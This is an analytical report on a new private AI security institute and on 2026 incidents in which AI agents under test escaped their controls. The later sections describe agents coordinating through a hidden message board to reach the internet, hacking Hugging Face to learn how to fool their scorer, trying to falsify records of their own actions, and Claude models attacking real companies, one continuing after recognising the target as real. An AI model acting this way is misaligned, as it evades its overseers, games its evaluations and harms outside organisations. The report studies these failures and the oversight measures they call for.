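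The test and evaluation programme would fit its framework to how the Pentagon buys and approves equipment. Scale AI, the partner named in the draft, supplies developers with training data and evaluations, and the armed forces with software. A good framework would specify what the office buying a model should test, how often, against what standard of human performance, and which failures should rule the model out.

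In the draft, the institute called its work on deterrence "the first sustained research program" on AI and deterrence. This isn't right. RAND published a study of AI and the risk of nuclear war in 2018, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute followed with three volumes in 2019 and 2020. The subject does deserve more work, though. A nuclear state deters attack by keeping some of its weapons where an enemy can't destroy them first, for example on submarines or trucks. Suppose it has *n* hidden launchers and an attacker can find each one with probability *s*, independently of the others. The chance that the attacker finds them all is

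P = sⁿ.

If an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each of eight launchers, its chance of finding all eight is 0.4%. That rises to 17% if the chance for each is 80%, and to 43% if it is 90%. If AI helps analysts search satellite images and sonar recordings, a country's deterrent could look safe for years and then become doubtful rather quickly. A government that fears losing its weapons may put them on high alert or be tempted to fire early. Real launchers share roads, bases and habits, so finding one may help an attacker find the next, which would make the chance of finding all eight higher than these figures.

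The course is the most modest of the four plans. George Mason's Schar School of Policy and Government would help develop it, and it would teach AI policy rather than how to use any vendor's product. It requires no secret information or unreleased models. Officials who take it might at least learn to ask which safeguards were turned off during a test.

### Decisions that nobody can rerun

Harris discussed testing on ChinaTalk, a podcast about China and technology. The hosts introduced the episode by asking how to evaluate a model for a war you can fight only once. According to the show's notes, he discussed why national security tests are nothing like the software benchmarks that developers optimise for. A software benchmark such as SWE-Bench Verified gives a model a known fault to fix, then runs the program to test the repair. Every task has a right answer, every failure counts the same,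 and anyone can rerun the whole set.

A useful test of a military model has to weigh each kind of error by its consequences, and somebody with the authority to do so has to choose the weights. One use discussed in the interview was targeting at a combatant command, the headquarters that runs American forces in a region. Suppose two models help such a headquarters sort 1,000 sites into military and civilian ones. Model A makes 50 mistakes, overlooking 45 military sites and marking 5 civilian ones as military. Model B makes 25 mistakes, overlooking 10 military sites and marking 15 civilian ones as military. B would score higher on a benchmark, with 97.5% accuracy to A's 95%. But B would also put three times as many civilian sites on a list of possible targets, so a commander bound by the law of armed conflict may well prefer A.

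Testers can at least count results across 1,000 sites, which they can't do for problems that, as the podcast put it, "you can't run ten times", such as negotiations with Iran. Suppose, hypothetically, that American negotiators must decide whether to offer Iran limited relief from oil sanctions in return for inspections or hold out for another month. Given the diplomatic cables, a model estimates a 70% chance that Iran will accept. The negotiators make the offer, and Iran refuses.

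This says surprisingly little about the model. A sound adviser who gives a 70% chance will see a refusal three times in ten. Compare it with a poor adviser who also said 70% when the evidence in the cables justified only 40%. A refusal has a 30% chance of following the sound advice and a 60% chance of following the poor advice, so it merely doubles the odds that the model is poor. Someone who began undecided would now be two-thirds sure. To reach odds of 20 to 1 against a model that really was poor, one would need about

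n ≈ ln 20 / [0.4 · ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.3)] ≈ 3.0 / 0.19 ≈ 16

comparable negotiations. The expression in square brackets is the average weight of evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that each new outcome adds. No government will conduct 16 such negotiations with Iran, let alone with the same leaders on both sides. Nobody will find out what holding out for a month would have achieved either. UK AISI, by contrast, could reset its simulated company network and let a model attack again, and even ten attempts left it with wide margins of error.

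Even though the negotiation can't be rerun, testers could give the model the same file 50 times, with the cables in a different order or an irrelevant name changed. If its estimate swings between 35% and 80%, the negotiators know not to rely on it, whatever Iran does. Regional specialists could grade its reasoning without being told whether a person or a model wrote it. Testers could also use past negotiations, but the outcomes are probably in the model's training data. Forecasts that can be checked within days, such as whether a ministry will reply by Monday, would soon give a usable score, though skill at those may not carry over to the main forecast.

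Strategy games are another substitute. In a separate episode, ChinaTalk interviewed John Chen, a University of Arizona professor who has had models play Civilization V, a computer game about building and defending an empire. The notes describe the models' second-order reasoning, or working out how others will react to one's moves, as terrible. The models also launched nuclear weapons despite instructions to behave ethically. Both would be serious flaws in an adviser on Iran, but the launches are weak evidence of what a model would recommend to a president, since human players also readily use nuclear bombs in Civilization because it is a game.

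Researchers have given this little attention. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* reports that benchmarking studies of language models grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, and that only about 2% of the total concerned defence. Most of those dealt with hacking or biosecurity. ChinaTalk has offered prizes totalling $25,000 for better ways to test models for diplomats and strategists, which suggests that the people who need such methods don't think they have them. If a headquarters could learn from the institute's framework how to examine a model before a decision like the one on Iran, the framework would be valuable even to those who doubt the institute's other plans.

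### Does anyone need a clearinghouse?

In its draft, the institute gave three reasons why nobody else was doing this work: antitrust law, developers' fear of being named, and weak government capacity. It claimed that each alone was enough to require a clearinghouse.

The institute overstated the antitrust problem when it wrote that developers cannot share findings directly without legal exposure. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have been exchanging jailbreaks since 2025. The argument also applies poorly to the Lab Distillation programme, which would send its summaries to federal officials, because competition law doesn't stop a developer from telling an agency what it has found. A go-between might help when information flows back to competitors, but only to a limited extent, because companies that fix prices through a third party still break the law.

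American antitrust regulators once gave some protection to information exchanges run by third parties. Under health care guidance from the 1990s, hospitals could generally exchange figures on prices and wages if an outside body collected them, the data were more than three months old, at least five hospitals contributed to each figure and none accounted for more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023. A clearinghouse for frontier AI would have struggled to meet those conditions anyway, because there are barely enough developers and a warning about a jailbreak is of little use after three months.

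Developers speak publicly about competitors' abilities and about threats that their own systems reveal, although the institute argued that they can't. Anthropic named GPT-5.5 when it argued that other models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. In *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a joint interview from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, Anthropic's representative thanked colleagues at OpenAI for exposing the distillation of American models.

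Still, an American company can easily denounce Chinese copying. It has much less reason to volunteer that its own unreleased model helped a tester with a pathogen. After Amazon's report led to a shutdown of nearly three weeks, a company might well prefer to raise a problem through an intermediary that would withhold the company's name. But officials can't act on a dangerous model without knowing which one it is, so an anonymous channel would suit warnings about attackers' methods, which apply to everyone's products, far better than warnings about a particular model.

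Weak government capacity is the best-supported reason for private security institutes. CAISI has $10 million a year, and the Pentagon has halved its office for operational testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* adds that the Pentagon lacks standard safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses, and so risks buying models that don't do what it needs.

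But governments can fix this if they want to. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, UK AISI has about 100 employees and £360 million of public money, and it published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. Congress could fund something similar, and the NSA and the weapons laboratories already have strong expertise in their own fields. An institute with four named directors and 14 advisers could help officials ask better questions and write better test plans, but it could hardly replace the people and computers needed to run the tests.

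The institute's independence from the developers may be a better argument for it than any it has made itself. The Frontier Model Forum already summarises findings across developers when it chooses to. In its June testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape*, it reported that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a set of hacking problems, and also cited GPT-5.5's success in UK AISI's tests. But the developers fund the Forum, and xAI isn't a member. An outsider could include xAI and be blunter about all of them.

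### Who pays, and who helps

The institute's ability to be blunt depends partly on its finances. In *The Team*, a page of the draft, the institute stated that CAIS "funds our work" and described itself as an independently governed affiliate. It has not always distinguished itself from CAIS in public. The Federation's profile lists Harris as head of "CAIS Federal", and the July release places the institute "at the Center for AI Safety" while calling it an independent organisation. None of these texts identifies who appoints Harris or could dismiss him.

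The Frontier Security Institute's draft *Frequently asked questions* says that the institute has its own leadership, editorial standards and mission, and that independence makes its work useful to both sides. The last point has some force, since a report that reads like advocacy won't persuade military officers, and CAIS gains little by funding work that officials ignore. But wanting to look independent won't protect anyone if CAIS dislikes a finding. A separate board, a grant for several years or a rule that CAIS can't see reports before publication would offer some protection, but the draft mentions none of these. It does promise developers "validation that the labs can stand behind", which is an odd promise to make before testing their systems.

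The Center for AI Safety itself argued in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that safety organisations soften their criticism of Anthropic because they fear losing funds that come, directly or indirectly, from the company's leaders. An institute with one funder has at least as much reason to soften its criticism of that funder.

That newsletter accompanied a campaign. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, CAIS published a statement saying that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people have signed it. The signatories include two Nobel laureates and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. CAIS also has connections with xAI. Kim came from xAI, and CAIS's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised the company.

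Some of the statement's complaints are well founded. Anthropic did drop its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell short. But the institute offers developers and agencies neutral ground, and Anthropic would now have to give findings about its unreleased models to an organisation funded by its public accuser. It could reasonably refuse, which would leave a large gap in any summary of frontier developers' findings.

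The institute doesn't simply repeat its funder's views. In *For National Security Leaders*, a page for agencies in the draft, the Frontier Security Institute wrote that AI adoption and American strategic advantage reinforce each other. CAIS, meanwhile, has been recruiting musicians and people in Hollywood to build public pressure for regulation. This difference is decent evidence that Harris can speak independently, although he took this position before his institute had published any research on it.

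Scale AI brings a more familiar conflict of interest. The Pentagon hired the company in 2024 to design a way of testing language models, and Scale has since worked on planning software for military headquarters. If the institute's framework resembled Scale's methods, the company would have an advantage in selling agencies tests that followed the framework. Meta, a frontier developer, also bought 49% of Scale in 2025, which gives it a large stake in a company that would help decide how to test its competitors' models. Scale has close ties to CAIS as well. The two built the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam together, and Kim once worked at Scale as an engineer.

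Federal purchasing rules generally stop a contractor that writes the specifications for a product from supplying it, but they might not cover a framework that a nonprofit gives away. The institute could remove most of the conflict of interest by publishing the framework in full, so that any competent company could run the tests, and by letting the Pentagon set the passing scores.

CAIS has its own theory of deterrence to defend. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, argued that great powers will deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They compared this with mutual assured destruction. One could object that a government can see a missile launch but may badly misjudge how close a rival's data centre is to a breakthrough. Publishing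 a serious study of such objections would do a lot for the institute's reputation, whatever the study concluded.

### Contracts and clearances

In its draft *Built for the decisions that actually get made*, the Frontier Security Institute claimed to have "no commercial pressure, no political alignment, no contracting incentive". The last claim is hard to reconcile with the plans in the same draft, which put Pelter in charge of contracting, among other things, and allow fellows to do acquisition support and advisory work for federal partners.

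The need for clearances would give the institute a further reason to seek contracts. Several of its staff have presumably held personal clearances, but an organisation also needs a facility clearance to keep classified files on its premises. It can't apply for one alone. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it, normally because a contract requires the access. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months. The institute hasn't announced one, and without it, staff would have to read classified material in an agency's building, on the agency's terms. If the institute gets a facility clearance, it will depend on the sponsor for work and will have to give up its claim about contracts.

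Some fellows have businesses in the same field. Sara Harmouch, for example, is chief executive of H9 Defense. According to the draft, fellows usually keep their main jobs, which may be at developers or defence contractors, and the institute reviews whatever they publish under its name. A list of each author's clients would be more useful to readers than an assurance that the institute has reviewed the text.

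The claim about politics is fairer. Harris was the Republican technology lead on the House committee, which should help him with the present administration, and the draft describes work meant to continue across administrations. Democratic majorities take over Congress in January 2027, and it should soon be clear whether he is as welcome in their offices.

### What it has delivered

In May 2026, Frontier Security Institute's *Research*, another page of the draft, listed the institute's publications as "forthcoming". Two months later, in the release about its fellows, the institute said it "produces" assessments, wargames and briefings for program offices, congressional staff and the intelligence community, but it did not name any. On 2 December, *CAIS Newsroom*, the press page of its parent, the Center for AI Safety, carried nothing about the institute after the launch. It also omits the announcement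 of the fellows, so it is an incomplete record.

Even so, the visible output of the first six months seems to be two announcements and some public comments, including Harris's interview. There is no sign yet of a published test framework, a summary of developers' findings or graduates from the George Mason course.

Six months is not long. Project RAND, funded by the Army Air Forces, took about seven to produce its first report, on the design of a satellite. The institute may also be doing its most useful work in private briefings, which leave no public record. But then developers and agencies deciding whether to trust it can't tell how much it is doing. It could publish a syllabus, or one worked example of a military test using unclassified material, without revealing secrets.

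### Other private institutes

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), another nonprofit, has a longer record. Its best-known project, the Ransomware Task Force, brought companies and officials together in 2021 and produced 48 recommendations. In March 2025, IST drew on eight years of working groups and private roundtables to propose six objectives for the White House's AI Action Plan. It has also promoted CATALINK, a secure system through which the leaders of nuclear states could talk in a crisis. The Frontier Security Institute will also work in that field.

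In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) published *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law. OpenAI wanted Congress to strengthen CAISI, write state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act into federal law, and then stop states from making their own rules. Readers can judge whether the commentary is fair by comparing it with the proposal. Such work requires no clearance or permission from a developer, but readers can't learn anything from it about a model that the developer has kept private.

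IST added new centers in September 2026. The Center for Frontier AI Security started in October 2025, eight months before the similarly named Frontier Security Institute. An agency choosing among such organizations should ask who funds each one and for how long, which unreleased models its staff have tested, whether anyone has sponsored it for a facility clearance, and what parts of its work outsiders can read.

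Commercial testers such as Apollo Research depend on customers who can switch to another tester if they dislike the results. FFRDCs depend on their government sponsors, but already have the secure buildings and cleared staff that a new nonprofit lacks.

A private nonprofit has one legal advantage in bringing people together. When a federal agency sets up a committee of outsiders to advise it, the Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires balanced membership, public notice and open meetings. Those rules usually do not apply when a private institute invites officials and developers on its own initiative. Freedom-of-information law does not cover the institute's own files, though it may cover papers the institute gives to an agency.

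The Frontier Security Institute's draft page *For AI Researchers* includes closed-door dialogue in its offer to developers. In private, an engineer could tell a colonel that a safeguard doesn't work without the admission reaching the press. But the same privacy would let a few companies press their case on military purchasing with nobody else in the room. Publishing the guest list and topics afterwards, but not who said what, would make such lobbying much harder to hide while still largely protecting the engineer's privacy.

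## Outside investigators and testers after the 2026 AI agent incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and datasets. OpenAI then let two nonprofits examine the agents' records: METR, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may misbehave. The two nonprofits published detailed findings, which the Frontier Security Institute has not yet done. In the following weeks, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during tests run by Irregular, a private firm.

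### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to find out how dangerous its models were. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking and intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions, using one of the company's internal software services as a message board. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems and took some private data and credentials.

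Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible. The next day, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover its agents' role, which it made public on 21 July. By then, the agents had also taken control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

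In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen an agent using such a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant that discovery was. Their staff rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, agents had set up a new board.

### What the investigators could see

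For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two of them from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged their behavior. OpenAI asked them to include the last question.

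OpenAI also chose the dates covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why the company missed the early signs.

Within those limits, the investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and private reasoning. At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them the transcripts of almost every agent that had used the board. To check for missing agents, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and checked whether they had a transcript from the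 agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

The investigators couldn't question the main model, an internal research prototype, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running the models in similar situations and searching their training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. Without these steps, the investigators could describe what the agents did but not how training had produced that behaviour.

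Three people could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Agents running on the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They noticed no lies but said they might have missed some. Using another company's model would have been safer, although OpenAI might not have wanted to show a competitor its model's private reasoning.

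OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except an outline of the investigators' terms. It let them print 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, and they paraphrased others. It also removed some details of how it had trained the main model. The investigators wrote that they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but admitted that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had affected how they drafted and redacted parts of the report. Investigators who depend on invitations are not fully independent, though a paid tester might have been even more cautious.

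### What they found, and where OpenAI differed

About 1,200 agents used the board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, people had previously thought only one or two were involved. The agents divided the work, and one became a coordinator that sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

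The investigators disagreed with OpenAI's first explanation of the motive. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. But by the time of the attack, the agents could already produce the answer to any task, using a method they had worked out within hours of setting up the board. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the attackers wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

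For the same reason, agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of a method for doing so. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the joint report, wrote that the agents seldom seemed to want to deceive people. This is only mildly reassuring, because the investigators relied on those same records of the agents' actions.

By 26 August OpenAI had moved closer to this view. It still called the search for solutions a primary cause, but it agreed that many agents had kept attacking Hugging Face because of the scorer, days after they had the right answer. The remaining difference is in emphasis, but it affects which remedy looks most useful. Hiding the solutions better would stop agents that are looking for answers, but it wouldn't have stopped the ones that already had them. Removing impossible tasks, or letting an agent report that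 it can't solve one, would address the cause more directly. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

Uninvited outsiders also made discoveries. In September, researchers who call themselves the Nightingale Collective reported more activity by OpenAI agents on other websites. They believed this activity came from a separate group of agents that had permission to use the web, according to Fortune (2026). Such researchers can publish without a developer's approval, but they can only study the traces that agents leave in public.

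### The Irregular incidents

Irregular, which has offices in Israel and the United States, builds simulated networks where developers can test their models' hacking skills. ComplexDiscovery points out that Irregular had no part in the Hugging Face attack. But after OpenAI disclosed that attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, all involving Irregular's environment, Claude broke into a total of three real organisations.

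In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and continued the attack after it identified the company as real. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious program on a public software site, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

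Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular had left the connection open. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and therefore thinks the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. This fairly describes how the incidents began, but it doesn't excuse Opus 4.7. It also excuses Mythos 5 less than it first did, because UK AISI later found that the model attacked just as often when told that its target was a real person.

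Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta had similar incidents in Irregular's tests, which they too blamed on a "misconfiguration". In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular accepted that it had unintentionally provided internet access and had missed that the fictional name matched a real web address. It said the public disclosures all concerned one underlying problem, and that it had waited for its customers to comment before publishing.

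Critics said Irregular's account lacked detail. It gave no dates and no total number of incidents. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said, "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". He also objected that incidents with the same cause are still separate incidents. The Record wrote that Irregular did not say whether the affected outsiders had been notified, but the firm wrote in its post that it made sure they were.

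| | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's tests with Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test environment | OpenAI | Irregular |
| Who turned off the usual filters | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| How agents reached the internet | They broke through OpenAI's controls | Irregular had left access open |
| Who discovered the attack | Hugging Face; OpenAI later traced it to its agents | Anthropic, in a review of old runs |
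| Outside investigation | METR and Redwood, published in August | METR, still at the planning stage a month after disclosure |

Irregular was responsible for the open connection and the badly chosen name. Anthropic was responsible for supplying a model without its usual filters, giving it false information about its surroundings and failing to say which systems were off limits. Neither company checked the connection beforehand or watched the runs as they happened, though both could have. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is the right attitude for a developer because the affected companies had no contract with Irregular and had never agreed to take part in a test.

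### Outsourcing a dangerous test

A specialist firm can build more varied tests than a developer could alone, and it can bring an outside perspective to the model. But when several developers use the same firm, one mistake can affect them all. Here a single open connection let the models of three competitors reach real companies. Irregular says it usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation involving thousands of simulations. A developer that wants results this quickly leaves its tester little time to check the equipment.

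Reading a sample of transcripts afterwards would be a poor safeguard, because the incidents were so rare. If reviewers read a random fraction *f* of the runs, their chance of finding at least one of Anthropic's six bad runs is

1 − (1 − f)⁶.

Reviewers who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have about a 4% chance of finding any of the attacks. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 55,000 runs, or 39%, and some of the attacks would be months old by then. Automatic monitoring can cover every run, but Irregular points out that ordinary security tools raise alarms constantly during a hacking test because the model is supposed to attack things. It is much easier to block internet access and then try to connect from inside the test environment before the model starts. Semafor, citing an unnamed source, reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely.

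The firm argues that some tests need the internet to be realistic, because real attackers use it. In such cases a developer could let the model reach only a short list of sites. The contract should also say who watches the runs, who can stop them, and who must warn a victim and how soon. Anthropic found the incidents on 24 July and contacted the three organisations and Irregular on 27 July, which is a long delay if another company's model has taken your passwords.

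Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that blocking internet access was one of the "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, thought that following every best practice might no longer be enough. Mittelsteadt is right about Irregular's tests, which needed an ordinary precaution, and Fredrikson is right about the OpenAI incident, in which agents got out even though the company had blocked internet access. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, better security controls alone won't prevent more escapes like OpenAI's.

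### Pledges and auditors

In September 2026, Amodei promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could notice a secret message board in May, whereas METR and Redwood arrived after the attack at the end of July. But evaluators who have to ask for each record, or whom the company can dismiss after a bad report, would be little better placed than the August investigators.

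These promises are voluntary, and either company can withdraw them. They also don't show that any evaluator has started work. Anthropic's experience with METR suggests that working out the details takes time. On 30 July, Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review of the Irregular incidents, in which METR would see all the transcripts and could query the models. About a month later, it still described the review as planned. If METR gets that access, it will be able to do what it couldn't at OpenAI.

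The Associated Press reported that six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised in the White House accord of 29 September to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force, so a company could fail to hire an auditor without breaking the law. A company's signature is also not evidence that an audit has taken place.

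American financial auditing shows how to make such a promise more useful. Since 2002, the auditor of a listed company has answered to a committee of independent directors rather than to the managers whose accounts it checks. A separate board inspects the auditors and can punish them. An AI auditor that a chief executive can choose and dismiss would have much the same difficulty as Irregular, whose customers are the companies it tests.

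### The October practices

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train or test agents. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISSI, the renamed testing centre, wrote them with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA, and that members of a NIST consortium commented on them. The practices follow five stages, which The National Law Review summarises. The table lists some of the practices beside failures from the summer.

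| Stage | What the agencies advise | A failure from the summer |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Assume that agents will find any gap; get leaders to accept the risk before a run starts | Irregular left the internet open, and Anthropic didn't check |
| Detect | Monitor agents in real time and keep them away from the monitoring | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents more than a week after it began |
| Respond | Keep the evidence; have people and unrelated models check key facts | The investigators relied on a model that had taken part |
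| Recover | Before restarting, verify that the new controls would have caught the incident | OpenAI resumed testing, and agents rebuilt the message board |
| Report | Tell victims, meet legal duties, then share lessons with agencies and the public | Irregular gave no count of its incidents |

The agencies also defined an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An attack caused by prompt injection doesn't count, because the agent is then following somebody's instructions. The Hugging Face attack clearly fits the definition. The Irregular cases are a little harder to classify, because Anthropic had told Claude to break into something, though nobody had told it to attack a real company. The agencies' examples include an agent using a weakness caused by human error, so such a case would probably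 still count as an incident even if the developer had left a connection open by mistake.

The practices are voluntary, and developers don't have to say whether they follow them, so outsiders can't easily tell how far they have been adopted. OpenAI had already announced tighter isolation and closer monitoring in August, and Anthropic had promised stricter checks on its suppliers, but these are the companies' own statements. The practices may still gain force indirectly. The National Law Review expects them to become the standard for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and expects the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance forms. A company that sues a developer after an attack could then argue that the developer acted unreasonably by ignoring free advice from three federal agencies.

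### Can outside testers replace the government?

According to MeriTalk, Representative Josh Gottheimer objects to relying on outside testers, arguing that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review.

The August investigation is decent evidence against his argument about skill. Three researchers took about a month to reconstruct an attack by hundreds of agents, and they corrected the developer's first explanation of it. His argument about capacity is stronger, because OpenAI supplied the records, the computing power and the software that read the transcripts. But the government's testing centre, CAISI, is not obviously better off. Its budget of $10 million a year comes to about $164,000 for six days, less than half the value of the investigators' free credits alone.

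Only some outside work requires a security clearance. Nobody needed one to read the agents' messages, which were commercial secrets rather than state secrets. An outside tester without clearance couldn't use the NSA's classified benchmark or judge a model's answers about warhead design, so Gottheimer is right about those reviews. But government status doesn't guarantee care, since UK AISI let agents loose on the live internet in the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

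Legal authority is a stronger argument for government review than either of the two arguments he gave. METR and Redwood had to accept OpenAI's dates, its redactions and its refusal to let them run the main model. An agency empowered by Congress could have asked about May as well as July, and could have ordered Irregular to say how many incidents there were.

Such an agency wouldn't need to do all the work itself. After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and testimony. It also brings in engineers from the manufacturer but keeps them out of the final analysis. A similar body for AI could hire METR or Redwood to read transcripts, pay for their computing, and publish their findings without asking the developer's permission.
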